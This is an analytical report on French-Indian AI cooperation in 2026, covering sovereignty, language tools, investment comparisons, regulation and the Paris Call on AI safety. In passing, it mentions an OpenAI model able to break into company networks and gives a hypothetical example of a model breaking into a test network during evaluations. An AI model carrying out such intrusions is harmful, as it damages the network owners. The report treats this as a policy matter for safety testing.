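The joint statement's section on sovereignty is mainly about defence, and the AI projects come under "Partnership for the People". The phrase "sovereign AI" does not appear in the statement. The two leaders committed to "secure and trustworthy AI" and to sharing AI resources openly. They also hoped that closer ties in the "sectors of the future" would strengthen their "decision-making autonomy".

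At the device's launch, Singh said complete sovereignty would mean controlling every layer of AI, from energy and data centres to chips, models and applications. He accepted that India did not have this control, but said it would be enough for now if India could choose which chips to buy and how, without conditions set by others. Bouverot said nobody, not even the United States, could do everything alone, so sovereignty meant "having a choice and building alternative solutions".

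At the health centre, Macron said the two countries "cannot rely solely on technologies created and managed elsewhere" (NDTV, 2026), which fits this weaker definition. The definition is realistic, but under it almost any purchase can count as sovereign if the buyer had a second offer. A stricter test would be whether a hospital or ministry could replace its supplier within, say, a year.

"Inclusive" is easier to define. Digital India's *Breaking Barriers* (2026) describes the aim as access to AI for every citizen "regardless of connectivity, literacy, or linguistic background". Macron extended the idea to Africa, calling for "bridging rather than dividing, creating rather than destroying, sharing rather than taking", according to ThePrint's *‘Technology with humanity’* (2026).

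Language is the hardest part of this promise for India. The device covers 22 languages. India's constitution also lists 22, which were the mother tongues of about 97% of the population in the 2011 census. But the census counts Bhojpuri, which has about 50 million speakers, as a form of Hindi, and a model trained on newsreaders' Hindi may not understand a Bhojpuri-speaking farmer. Macron was right that "AI that doesn't understand dialects is not AI for all", and by that standard 97% is too high an estimate of the share of people the device can serve. Bhashini has begun to fill some of the gaps, such as by digitising Bhili, a tribal language with no script of its own.

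Training data can lack knowledge as well as words. Singh described a scene from *Humans in the Loop*, a drama that he called a documentary, in which a young tribal woman labels pictures for an American company. She refuses to mark an insect as a pest because she knows that it eats only dying leaves. The scene is fictional, but the problem is real, because an AI model trained to label the insect a pest could tell a farmer to spray a harmless insect.

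### A farmer's missing payment

India already uses public language tools to reach farmers. Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot in use since 2023, answers questions about PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays landowning farmers 6,000 rupees a year in three instalments. A farmer in Maharashtra who speaks only Marathi could, for example, ask it why she has not received her latest 2,000 rupees.

She asks about the payment aloud on a phone. Bhashini's models turn her speech into text and translate it. The chatbot identifies her question as one about payment status and looks up her record in the scheme's database, which identifies her by her national digital identity. The record might show that she has not completed an identity check. She then hears the answer translated into Marathi, telling her what she has to do. Once she has done it, the government can pay the money straight into her bank account.

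AI does only part of this work. India spent years building the identity system, the database and the bank transfer, and without them even a perfect Marathi translator could not tell her where her money was. This is a stronger argument for India's approach than Macron's street vendor example, because it shows why a country with good public systems may get more from a modest AI model than a country without them gets from a better one.

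The French-Indian device would not help with this question offline because it could not look up her record. It would be more useful in a field with no signal, where she could show it a diseased leaf and ask what to do. India also has other ways to extend the online service, including VoicERA, which it launched at the summit. Digital India's *VoicERA Launched on BHASHINI National Infrastructure at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes VoicERA as open-source software for voice AI.

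Use of the chatbot is still modest. The Indian government reported in 2025 that the chatbot answered more than 20,000 questions a day in 11 languages, or about 7 million a year. That is roughly one question a year for every 13 farmers in the scheme.

Bhashini is also used in hospitals. In November 2026 it demonstrated how AIIMS uses its speech tools to help doctors and patients who speak different languages, according to Prokerala's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026). The partners named in that report are all Indian. France has joined a programme that India had already built and was expanding by itself, so the projects are more likely to last, but Macron can take less credit for them.

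### From Mumbai to Nice and Paris

The Year of Innovation is a programme of events rather than a fund. In June 2026 it came to France with Bharat Innovates, an exhibition of Indian technology start-ups in Nice, and VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. Such events help founders meet investors and customers they could not easily reach from India. Their value depends on the resulting contracts and investments, which visitor and stand counts do not measure well. These deals can take months or years, and organisers rarely track them.

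India also held a BRICS edition of Bharat Innovates in New Delhi in September. Modi and other leaders saw products from 37 start-ups, including an AI system for diagnosing heart disease and another for cervical cancer screening, according to Hindustan Times' *37 Indian deep-tech startups attend Bharat Innovates event* (2026). Using the same format with other countries is sensible marketing, and it shows that France is one of several partners India is courting.

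Some less visible commitments in the joint statement may have more effect. The two governments want 30,000 Indian students in France by 2030, up from 10,000. Some will presumably join French AI laboratories and companies, which need recruits. Ten Indian start-ups had already spent time at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris, and France promised to bring VivaTech to India with the Bangalore Tech Summit. But the leaders were still urging "early finalization" of a joint call for research projects in AI and applied mathematics, so scientists could not yet apply for that funding when Macron spoke.

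Technology has also moved from India to France. France was the first European country to accept UPI, the Indian payment system that Macron praised. So far, UPI in France mainly helps Indian tourists in a few large shops.

### India's agreements with the United States

On 20 February, the day after Macron's speech, India signed two agreements with the United States at the summit. One was the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things AI needs, largely so that its members depend less on China. The other was a bilateral statement on AI, which favours light regulation and private investment. Neither is a binding treaty, and both, like the French-Indian statement, leave most of the work to later talks and to companies.

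Companies had already promised far larger investments in India. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI data centre hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years, and Amazon $35 billion by 2030. The three pledges total $67.5 billion, almost 170 times the initial funding of Current AI, which works worldwide rather than only in India.

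The comparison is a little unfair to France. The American figures are plans, Amazon's includes its shops and deliveries, and all three companies expect to make a profit. Current AI pays for things that the market neglects, such as tools for languages whose speakers have little money. A good speech model for Bhili can be built for less than $15 billion. But to train and run large models for 1.4 billion people, India needs data centres and advanced chips, for which it relies mainly on American companies and on Indian ones that buy American chips.

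France's strongest business with India is in defence and aerospace. The joint statement has long passages on helicopters, submarines and jet engines, and India's order for 26 Rafale naval fighters alone is worth about $7 billion. The AI partnership benefits from the trust built over decades of such deals, but it is a small part of the relationship.

People involved in the partnership judge it favourably. Modi called the health and digital science centres "examples of futuristic India-France cooperation". Singh called France a trusted partner with "complementary strengths" and hoped that joint work could become "an example for the whole world". On the French side, Bouverot said the two countries "can and will" build alternatives together, and the Paris Brain Institute saw "a lot of potential".

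Indian officials see no contradiction in signing with both France and the United States. If sovereignty means having a choice, as Singh and Bouverot said, India gains from a French offer even when it accepts the American one, because a buyer with two suppliers can bargain. The French offer gives India leverage in health research and language tools, where France or Current AI could plausibly do the work, but very little over advanced chips, which France does not make either. Singh expected India to design its own chip within three to five years and be able to manufacture chips in five to ten.

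## Concentrated AI power and the attempt to build alternatives

India's weak position over chips is part of a wider problem. Macron had that wider problem in mind in New Delhi when he said that "big tech got even bigger" and that no country had to be only a market for foreign models. Since then he has won an even larger pledge of investment in French data centres, but the money comes from Japan and the data centres will probably use American chips.

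### Modi on monopoly and Guterres on billionaires

Modi said AI "must not be a monopoly, but a multiplier", according to PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Macron had avoided the word "monopoly". Modi made the remark under accessibility, one of a list of principles whose initials spell *manav*, Hindi for "human", so he was talking more about who gets to use AI than about who owns it. He proposed openness as the remedy, saying that some countries and companies develop AI in secret as a strategic asset, whereas open code would let millions of young people make it better and safer.

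Guterres was blunter about the owners in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, saying that a few governments should not settle AI's future among themselves, and that it should not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires" either. He asked for a Global Fund on AI to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. His target was $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the largest companies. Amazon's 2025 revenue was over $700 billion, and $3 billion is less than half of 1% of that.

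Neither Macron nor Guterres mentioned competition law, the usual legal remedy for a monopoly, and Modi's principles did not include it. All three wanted something from the companies they were criticising. *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (Mishra, 2026) says that the Indian government seemed "content to secure a seat at the global power table" and to seek investment from firms it had criticised.

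Mishra's best example is UPI, the payment system that lets the street vendor in Macron's story take free payments by phone. The system is Indian and public, but two American-owned apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, handle about 80% of the payments, so the vendor probably uses one of them. This dependence is fairly mild, because UPI works the same way with every app and the vendor could switch to an Indian one in minutes. The chips that run AI models have no shared system that makes switching this easy.

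### Models, chips and cloud services

| Layer | Who leads | Where Europe and India stand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; Chinese developers lead in open-weight models | Mistral, Sarvam and BharatGen build their own, some way behind |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 80% of the market for AI chips by most estimates in 2025 | Very little |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC of Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips | ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them |
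| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with a little over 60% of the world market in 2025 | European companies had about 15% of the European market |

The cloud figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market analyst. European companies have lost the most market share in cloud computing, where they held almost 30% in 2017.

Concentration in the market for AI models is mainly national. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete hard, and a customer who dislikes one can move to another, so "monopoly" describes the market poorly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European institutions. A French company can choose among leading suppliers, but they all answer to the US government.

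The word fits chips better. Google and Amazon design some of their own, which limits Nvidia's power over them, but a smaller buyer usually has to accept Nvidia's terms or try AMD, which is also American.

The most complete monopoly in the AI supply chain belongs to a European company, ASML, whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Macron did not mention this in New Delhi, though ASML is also Mistral's largest outside shareholder. The machines give Europe some leverage, but less than their importance suggests. They contain American parts, and the US government has already persuaded the Dutch government to restrict their sale to China. Withholding them would also hurt Europe, which buys the finished chips.

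### Nearly $700 billion in one year

Kratsios's figure of nearly $700 billion for infrastructure spending in 2026 is close to what the four American companies were planning at the start of the year, which came to up to about $670 billion. Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, was spending at a rate of about $150 billion a year.

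The table converts euros at $1.15 and assumes, for comparison only, that France and the EU spread their money evenly over five years.

| Plan | Total | Average per year | What has been spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American companies | Nearly $700 billion | Nearly $700 billion | Full-year figures are due in early 2027; about $400 billion in 2025 |
| Pledges for France, February 2025 | €109 billion ($125 billion) | $25 billion | Unclear; Macron cited €58 billion for 2025 |
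| EU's InvestAI | €200 billion ($230 billion) | $46 billion | Unclear; the largest computing centres were at the bidding stage in mid-2026 |

At their current rate of spending, the American companies would use up the French total in a little over two months and the European total in about four. America's economy is about nine times as large as France's, but its companies' yearly spending is 28 times as large.

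The American companies also have the best record of actually spending the money. They can pay for much of it from existing profits, and they report their spending every quarter. By contrast, Bird & Bird's *Paris AI Summit* describes Europe's €109 billion as private investment from foreign and domestic companies, for data centres, partnerships and chip manufacturing. The French government can help with permits and electricity, but it can't make those companies invest. Macron's €58 billion for 2025 is more than half the total. That would be very fast spending for data centres, so he was probably counting projects that companies had only confirmed or started.

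Macron said in New Delhi that Europe had "committed" its €200 billion, according to Digital Watch's transcript. When the Commission launched InvestAI, it said it would "mobilise" the money, and three-quarters was to come from private investors. The firmest part was €20 billion for up to five very large computing centres. By June 2026 a group of eight French companies had submitted a bid to host one, according to Nvidia, so the EU cannot have built much with that money yet.

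The three totals overlap. Amazon's spending includes data centres in France and India, and some investors behind the French pledges may also count towards the European total. Adding France's €109 billion to the EU's €200 billion would therefore exaggerate what Europe has.

### Mistral's models and Nvidia's chips

Mistral is the only European company still trying to build large general models at close to the leaders' scale. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company was growing quickly, and its yearly revenue had reached around $400 million by early 2026, but OpenAI's was about 50 times as much.

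Macron used Mistral, which is trying to become more than a developer of models, as his example of European scale. He noted that it had just announced a data centre in Sweden and bought Koyeb, a French cloud start-up, and said it was building "an actual European AI cloud". The plan makes sense because a customer who runs a French model on Amazon's servers still depends on an American company, but building the cloud also makes Mistral a much larger buyer of American chips.

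Nvidia, in an account that also advertises its products, says Mistral's first deployment consists of 18,000 of its GB200 systems and is already in operation. Mistral is building a 44-megawatt data centre south of Paris and wants 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027. Its next planned project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus, which it is developing with Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe’s Last Chance*, an opinion piece in favour of Europe building more, puts the investment at around €8.5 billion. It argues that the campus would be the largest data centre in the world if it opened today, but only medium-sized by the time it reaches full capacity in 2030.

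Nvidia is Mistral's supplier, partner and investor. The Star's *Europe fights for AI independence to avoid becoming tech ‘colony’* (2025) describes a dinner at the Élysée Palace in June 2025 at which Macron celebrated the two companies' deal to build France's largest data centres. Nvidia's Jensen Huang teased the guests that France and Europe were "too slow". Huang has good reason to want Europe to hurry. Google designs many of the chips it uses, so Nvidia can sell more when a country buys chips to build its own AI than when it rents AI from Google.

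Other French companies that Macron praised depend on Nvidia for more than hardware. H Company, the start-up behind the hospital project in Bengaluru, is building AI agents on Nemotron, Nvidia's open models. This dependence is fairly safe because H Company can keep a copy of an open model and continue to use it whatever Nvidia does. If Nvidia stopped releasing new versions, though, H Company would have to pay for improvements itself.

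### Sarvam and BharatGen

Macron's description of India's strategy as small, task-specific models that run on a smartphone was already out of date. During the summit week Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, presented a model with 105 billion parameters, far too large for any phone. BharatGen, a government-funded project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented one with 17 billion. These were probably among the three launches that Modi welcomed in his speech. BharatGen has about $100 million from the national AI programme and hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter model.

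The contrast between "granular and smart" and "sovereign and scaled" does not match what developers in either country are doing. Small models remain part of India's plan, and Sarvam makes speech and translation models that work on phones, but India also wants large models. France has small models too. Mistral sells models for laptops and phones, and the French company Linagora has trained three for the French language, the smallest with only one billion parameters.

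Indian developers have one technical advantage at home. A language model breaks text into pieces called tokens, and customers usually pay by the token. Splitting designed mainly for English can break a single Hindi or Tamil word into many tokens. Sarvam reported in 2024 that existing multilingual models needed four to eight tokens for a word in an Indian language, while its own needed between 1.4 and 2.1. At the same price per token, a question would therefore cost about half as much or less on Sarvam's model, with a similar saving in time. American companies have since narrowed the gap by giving their models larger vocabularies, so this advantage may not last.

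India relies on the same chip supplier as France, Nvidia. The government lent Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia processors to train its large models. narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi takes part in Leaders' Plenary Session* (2026) reports a February plan to add 24,000 GPUs within six months to the 38,000 that Macron had praised. The resulting 62,000 would be useful to universities and start-ups, but Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 for its own use in a single data centre a year earlier.

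The American investment firm Lightspeed also backed both countries' alternatives. In 2023 it led Mistral's first funding round and a $41 million round for Sarvam. In 2025 Sarvam built a model by further training one of Mistral's open-weight models on Indian languages. This was probably the closest thing to the French-Indian AI that Macron talked about, and Sarvam could build it without a summit because anyone could download and adapt Mistral's model.

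### SoftBank's €75 billion

*Macron and Modi court tech CEOs in AI infrastructure race* (Stan, July 2026) reported that Macron had secured a €75 billion data centre deal with SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, after texting its founder, Masayoshi Son. The deal is worth more than two-thirds of the total Macron had announced in Paris the year before. Modi secured $48 billion from Amazon after meeting its chief executive, although this may include the $35 billion Amazon had promised in 2025.

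Much of the Paris total already consisted of pledges from foreign investors. The United Arab Emirates promised €30 billion to €50 billion and the Canadian investment company Brookfield €20 billion, which together made up between 46% and 64% of the total.

Such money may make France less dependent for some parts of a data centre but not others. The building stays under French law, so a French court could order it to keep operating. The chips will almost certainly be American designs. The most important unknown is who will rent the capacity. If SoftBank rents it to Mistral and French laboratories, they will gain computing power they could not afford to build. If SoftBank rents it to OpenAI, in which it is one of the largest investors, France will host American AI and earn some tax and rent.

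SoftBank and MGX were also two of the four original investors in Stargate, the American data centre project that Macron had mentioned in New Delhi. This doesn't mean they will neglect France, since investors often back competitors and both have an interest in making their French data centres profitable. But it is hard to describe the French data centres as a third way when the same companies are also funding Stargate.

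Electricity could become a source of conflict too. A 1.4-gigawatt campus running constantly would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year, or 14% of the 90 terawatt-hours that Macron said France had exported. If foreign companies take the best grid connections first, French developers may lose the country's main advantage to their competitors. France is still better off with the data centres, because it could not have raised €75 billion of public money for them, and a government can make permits and grid connections conditional on access for local companies.

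### Self-reliance, the American stack and managed interdependence

Everyone in this argument claims to support sovereign AI, including the White House. They disagree about which parts a country has to control itself.

Supporters of self-reliance want Europe or India to own as much as possible. Letters from Prometheus calls for a five-gigawatt data centre by 2030 and says the capital "must come from within Europe", perhaps through a joint fund that would give other European countries a stake in Mistral's success. Their main argument is that a foreign supplier can stop serving a customer for reasons unrelated to the customer's own country. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and restored them only after Nayara went to court. Microsoft is American, but EU sanctions prompted the suspension, so an Indian who wants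 independence may not see Europe as an obviously safe choice.

Neither can be completely self-reliant, mainly because of chips. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for chips. Partial self-reliance is possible but expensive, and if a government makes hospitals and companies buy weaker local models, patients and customers bear part of the cost.

The US government proposes nearly the opposite. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" and advised countries to seek strategic autonomy and rapid adoption instead of full self-sufficiency. Under the American AI Exports Program, partner countries can build on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data at home. The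 US government promised new loans, a fund at the World Bank and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. A "National Champions Initiative" would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the package.

The American offer is a serious one, particularly for a country with no equivalent of Mistral or Sarvam, because it provides good technology now and help with paying for and installing it. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets Kratsios's references to autonomy and partnership as a willingness to adapt American products to local needs. A national champion might also gain customers it could never reach alone, though probably by supplementing American products rather than competing with them.

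The weak point is control. American law can oblige an American company to hand over data even when it is stored in another country. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French senator under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never be handed over in this way without French approval. The export programme also cannot guarantee that this administration or a later one will keep selling, as the Commerce Department's chip licensing rule of November 2026 showed.

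Brookings, an American think tank, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels take the third position, that control of every layer is "structurally infeasible" for most countries, and propose "managed interdependence" instead. A government would map what it depends on, deal first with the parts it can realistically change, spread its purchases among several suppliers, and insist on common standards so that it can switch between them.

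A tax office, for example, might run a chatbot that uses an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips. The office could test a Mistral model against OpenAI's on a thousand taxpayer questions and keep it ready as a substitute, which might take a few weeks. Moving to another cloud company could take months, or less if the office had avoided features that only Microsoft offers. The office could do nothing about the chips. Losing access to the model would disrupt the chatbot immediately, but chips already in a data centre keep working after their maker stops selling, so losing the supply would matter when the operator next needed to expand or replace its equipment.

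That difference makes the Brookings and CEPS approach more practical than it first sounds. A country can remove the dependence that would hurt it soonest at a fairly modest cost, and keep depending on others for chips for much longer. France and India already do something close to this, whatever they call it. Brookings praises India for using AI to improve its public digital systems in 22 languages without trying to build every layer itself.

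Mishra sees the same policy as India giving up its claim to lead the Global South for investment. Both descriptions fit the facts, and which is more accurate again depends on whether Indian ministries can change suppliers in practice. Managed interdependence also works best for large buyers. India can bargain with Amazon because Amazon wants 1.4 billion potential customers, but a country of five million people has to accept more of the seller's terms.

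### Closed models and a call for faster investment

On 14 June 2026, at the exhibition of Indian start-ups in Nice, Macron warned that the problem was getting worse. Paris Guardian's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026) quotes him as seeing a temptation "to close up the AI models and to make them a power tool". He said this had happened "in recent days" but named no company or government. He said France and India believed in open models "for the greater good".

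His concern was reasonable, because a country needs the owner's permission to keep using a closed model it rents, but can keep an open-weight model it has downloaded. Open models are also the main reason Sarvam and H Company could build on other people's work so cheaply.

But openness conflicts with Macron's other claim in New Delhi, that Europe is a safe space. The AI Office can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the EU market, and the developer can then switch off access. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall it from the thousands of computers that already hold a copy. This hardly matters for a model that translates tax forms, but keeping a model closed may be the responsible choice if it can break into other companies' networks, as OpenAI's did a month after the Nice speech. Macron did not say which models he would keep closed.

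By December Macron was asking for speed. On 2 December seven EU countries, including France, Germany and Italy, launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission. It will be a non-profit laboratory for research that is too slow to interest venture capital and needs too much computing power for a university. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the promised initial funding at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, will provide €800 million of it over five years. Governments plan to add 100 million hours of GPU time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously.

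The four American companies plan to spend €800 million roughly every 12 hours. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory is supposed to look for new methods beyond today's language models, and a good idea can cost little. But its results will be open to everyone, so American companies could adopt a breakthrough as fast as European ones, and they have far more computing power to exploit it. The laboratory will help Europe most if it keeps researchers there who would otherwise leave.

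The next day Macron spoke at Adopt AI, a business conference in Paris. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that he called for more public and private investment so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China. He also told companies to adopt AI but keep hiring young people. According to Stanciuc's *Macron says refusing to hire young people because of AI is ‘stupidity’* (2026), he said that factories that bought robots 30 years ago saved jobs, while those that refused them closed. If European companies adopt AI quickly, many will buy from American suppliers, which have the strongest models and most of the cloud capacity, since the new laboratory is years away from offering an alternative.

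## Writing AI rules with India and other allies

By early December 2026, France and India had written no binding AI rules together. Two voluntary texts come closest to what Macron promised in New Delhi, when he spoke of shaping "the rules of the game" with allies such as India. India drafted the New Delhi Declaration, which almost every large power endorsed, but it contains no rules. Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The Paris Call has more substance, but India did not sign it.

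### The text of the New Delhi Declaration

The full declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, is about three pages long and has a short passage on each of the summit's seven themes, from skills to energy. In most passages, the governments agree that something is desirable, such as affordable access to AI, and then "take note of" a scheme that India has prepared. In diplomatic language, this means they acknowledge that the scheme exists without promising to support it.

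The schemes include a charter on access to basic AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy, a network of scientific institutions and a guide to training workers. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Its closest thing to an obligation is a promise to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and it would be very hard to show that a government had broken it.

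In the declaration's passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice. A small country's regulator could borrow a test for bias from it instead of designing one. But the words "safety", "risk" and "children" do not appear in the declaration, although many of the same governments had made risk their main subject at Bletchley.

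Macron's speech on 19 February came too late to change the summit declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to the EU's member governments on 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word. French officials may have influenced earlier drafts, but child protection, which Macron called a priority in his speech, is missing from both versions.

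### How many governments endorsed it

Sources disagree on how many signatories the summit declaration has because the number rose after the summit. Vaishnaw, India's electronics minister, gave the first official figure on 21 February. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*, he said that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed. The newspaper's headline counted all 88 as countries. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* lists 91 endorsers.

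The foreign ministry now lists 92 endorsements, from 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list is undated, but Brookings gave the same total on 12 March, so the last endorsements probably arrived within three weeks of the summit.

Every G7 member, including the United States, is on the list of endorsers, as are China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Governments that agree on little else could all endorse the declaration because it required nothing of them. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, are missing, which is awkward for a summit that India presented as the Global South's turn to lead.

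### Why Washington signed and Brussels hesitated

The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. That statement had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, and its signatories wanted more coordination in the international governance of AI. The New Delhi Declaration contains the phrases "respecting national sovereignty" and "respecting national laws", but not the words "inclusive", "sustainable" or "governance". The Trump administration could therefore endorse it in the same week that Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

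Brookings suggests that Washington's endorsement of the declaration might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. A simpler explanation is commercial. The declaration is largely about spreading AI more widely, which suits a government that wants to sell the American AI stack. The United States was also signing two agreements with India that week, so it would have been awkward to refuse a harmless text from the host.

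The EU had more doubts about the declaration than the Americans did, at least about the new bodies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *How India’s AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures*, reported the week of the summit that Brussels thought India's proposals largely duplicated the work of the United Nations. The UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The EU had also been uneasy about commitments implied in an earlier draft. Bertuzzi expected it to sign the declaration without backing the new bodies, to avoid tension with an important trade partner. The EU and India had concluded free trade talks three weeks before.

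"Take note of" was convenient wording because it let the EU sign the whole text without taking on any obligation to India's initiatives. The EU's worry about duplication was reasonable, since a small government with three AI experts can't send them to every new body. That worry applies least to the Trusted AI Commons, because neither of the two UN bodies is meant to distribute testing tools.

### Regulation "only when necessary"

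If France and India wrote rules together, they would have to start from very different laws. In January 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry (not Sriram Krishnan of the White House), said India would regulate AI "only when necessary". *Taking stock*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, reports that he explained that India leaves AI to each sector's regulators, such as the central bank and the securities regulator, instead of passing one detailed national law.

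The ministry had set out this policy in its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. The guidelines, which are voluntary for companies, advise against a separate AI law for now because existing laws on data, consumer protection and crime cover many of the harms. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They also propose a national database of AI incidents and a larger role for India's AI Safety Institute.

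On general AI law, then, Macron's chosen ally is closer to Kratsios, who also wants regulation by sector, than to the European Union.

India has been much stricter about what people see online. On 10 February 2026, nine days before Macron's speech, the ministry issued rules on pictures, sound and video that AI has made or altered. FPF calls the rules India's first formal framework for such content. Platforms must label it, block child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and take down prohibited content within three hours. The previous limit for obeying an official order was 36 hours.

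| Subject | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| General law on AI | None | AI Act |
| A program that scores loan applicants | The central bank supervises the bank that uses it | High-risk rules for the maker and the bank from December 2027 |
| The most powerful AI models | Voluntary guidelines | Binding safety duties, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Duties on platforms since February 2026 | Duties on developers and publishers since August 2026 |
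| Deadline for removing illegal content | Three hours | No general deadline; one hour for terrorist content after an official order |

Three hours is also far less than the 48 hours that American law allows for removing intimate images. Speed matters to victims of deepfakes because people can copy a picture thousands of times in a day. But the same deadline applies to other prohibited content, and it leaves platforms little time to check whether an order is lawful, so their safest choice is to obey. Indian digital rights campaigners object that this encourages platforms to remove lawful posts, including criticism of the government.

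### Where India and Europe could agree

Synthetic content is the most promising subject for a common rule. FPF reports that Modi called at the summit for mandatory authenticity labels. Both sides already require some form of labelling, and they could agree on one technical format so that an Indian social network could read the invisible mark added by a French image generator. Without one, the network may not recognise the mark and could show the picture unlabelled. Agreeing on a format would not require a treaty or a change in either side's view of AI regulation.

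Both also forbid AI-generated child abuse material and sexual deepfakes. FPF describes child safety as a rare point of agreement across countries, but says they differ on age checks, parental consent and platform liability. France and India agree on illegal images but not on a minimum age for social media.

Testing is a less obvious area for cooperation. FPF counts more than 200 regulatory sandboxes for supervised testing around the world, 70 of them for AI. India's central bank has run one since 2022 for products that fall under several regulators, and the AI Act also provides for sandboxes. If French and Indian regulators agreed beforehand on what to measure, a start-up in Bengaluru could use its results from an Indian sandbox when it applied to sell in France.

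They would still disagree about what should happen to a company that never runs the test. Suppose a firm sells a program for scoring loan applicants in Mumbai and Paris. French and Indian experts might agree on how to check it for bias against women. From December 2027, the firm would need to meet the EU's requirements before putting a new program on the French market. In India, the central bank might expect the banks it supervises to have the program checked, but no general AI law would stop the firm from selling it. A common test would save the firm money without giving Indian borrowers the same rights as French ones.

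Agreeing on rules for police use of AI would be harder still. Indian police forces widely use facial recognition, and the AI Act mostly bans police from using it live in public places. Europeans would also be reluctant to copy India's three-hour takedown deadline for content in general.

There is a case for leaving such differences alone. At a summit panel that FPF helped organise, Gail Kent of Google said that people in India rely heavily on voice, video and images rather than text, so their safety and privacy problems need local attention. Google would benefit from rules that suit its products, but the point is sensible. A warning written in English does little for someone who speaks to a chatbot in Tamil. FPF worries less about countries having different rules than about rules that don't work or that small companies can't afford to follow.

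### The Paris talks of November 2026

Macron made his most serious attempt at common rules nine months after the New Delhi summit, mostly with other partners. On 9 November, about 50 people joined talks at the Élysée Palace or by video. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) names among the participants the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also took part. The communiqué does not mention India.

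The number of signatories changed here too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four research or campaign groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation.

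The nine governments include four G7 members, but not the United States, Germany or Italy. The EU is also missing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed, but China, Google and Meta had not.

Macron wrote on X that "all" the participants had made commitments on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists these as independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. "All" seems too strong, since Bessent took part and the United States did not sign.

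### Independent public assessment

The signatories want a common framework for testing advanced models, particularly for risks of cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish all but the sensitive results in a standard format and in a shared public collection.

A common method matters because small differences between tests can produce very different results. For example, a model might have a 20% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. A Japanese laboratory that allows one attempt would report a success rate of 20%. A British laboratory that allows ten independent attempts, and counts at least one break-in as a success, would report about 89%. A minister comparing the two figures might think the laboratories had tested different models.

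The exception for sensitive findings is necessary, because a detailed account of how a model attacked a network could help a criminal repeat the attack. But the signatories did not decide who would judge what is sensitive. If each company decides for itself, the public may see mostly the reassuring results. The signatories also attached conditions to outside testing, which developers will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

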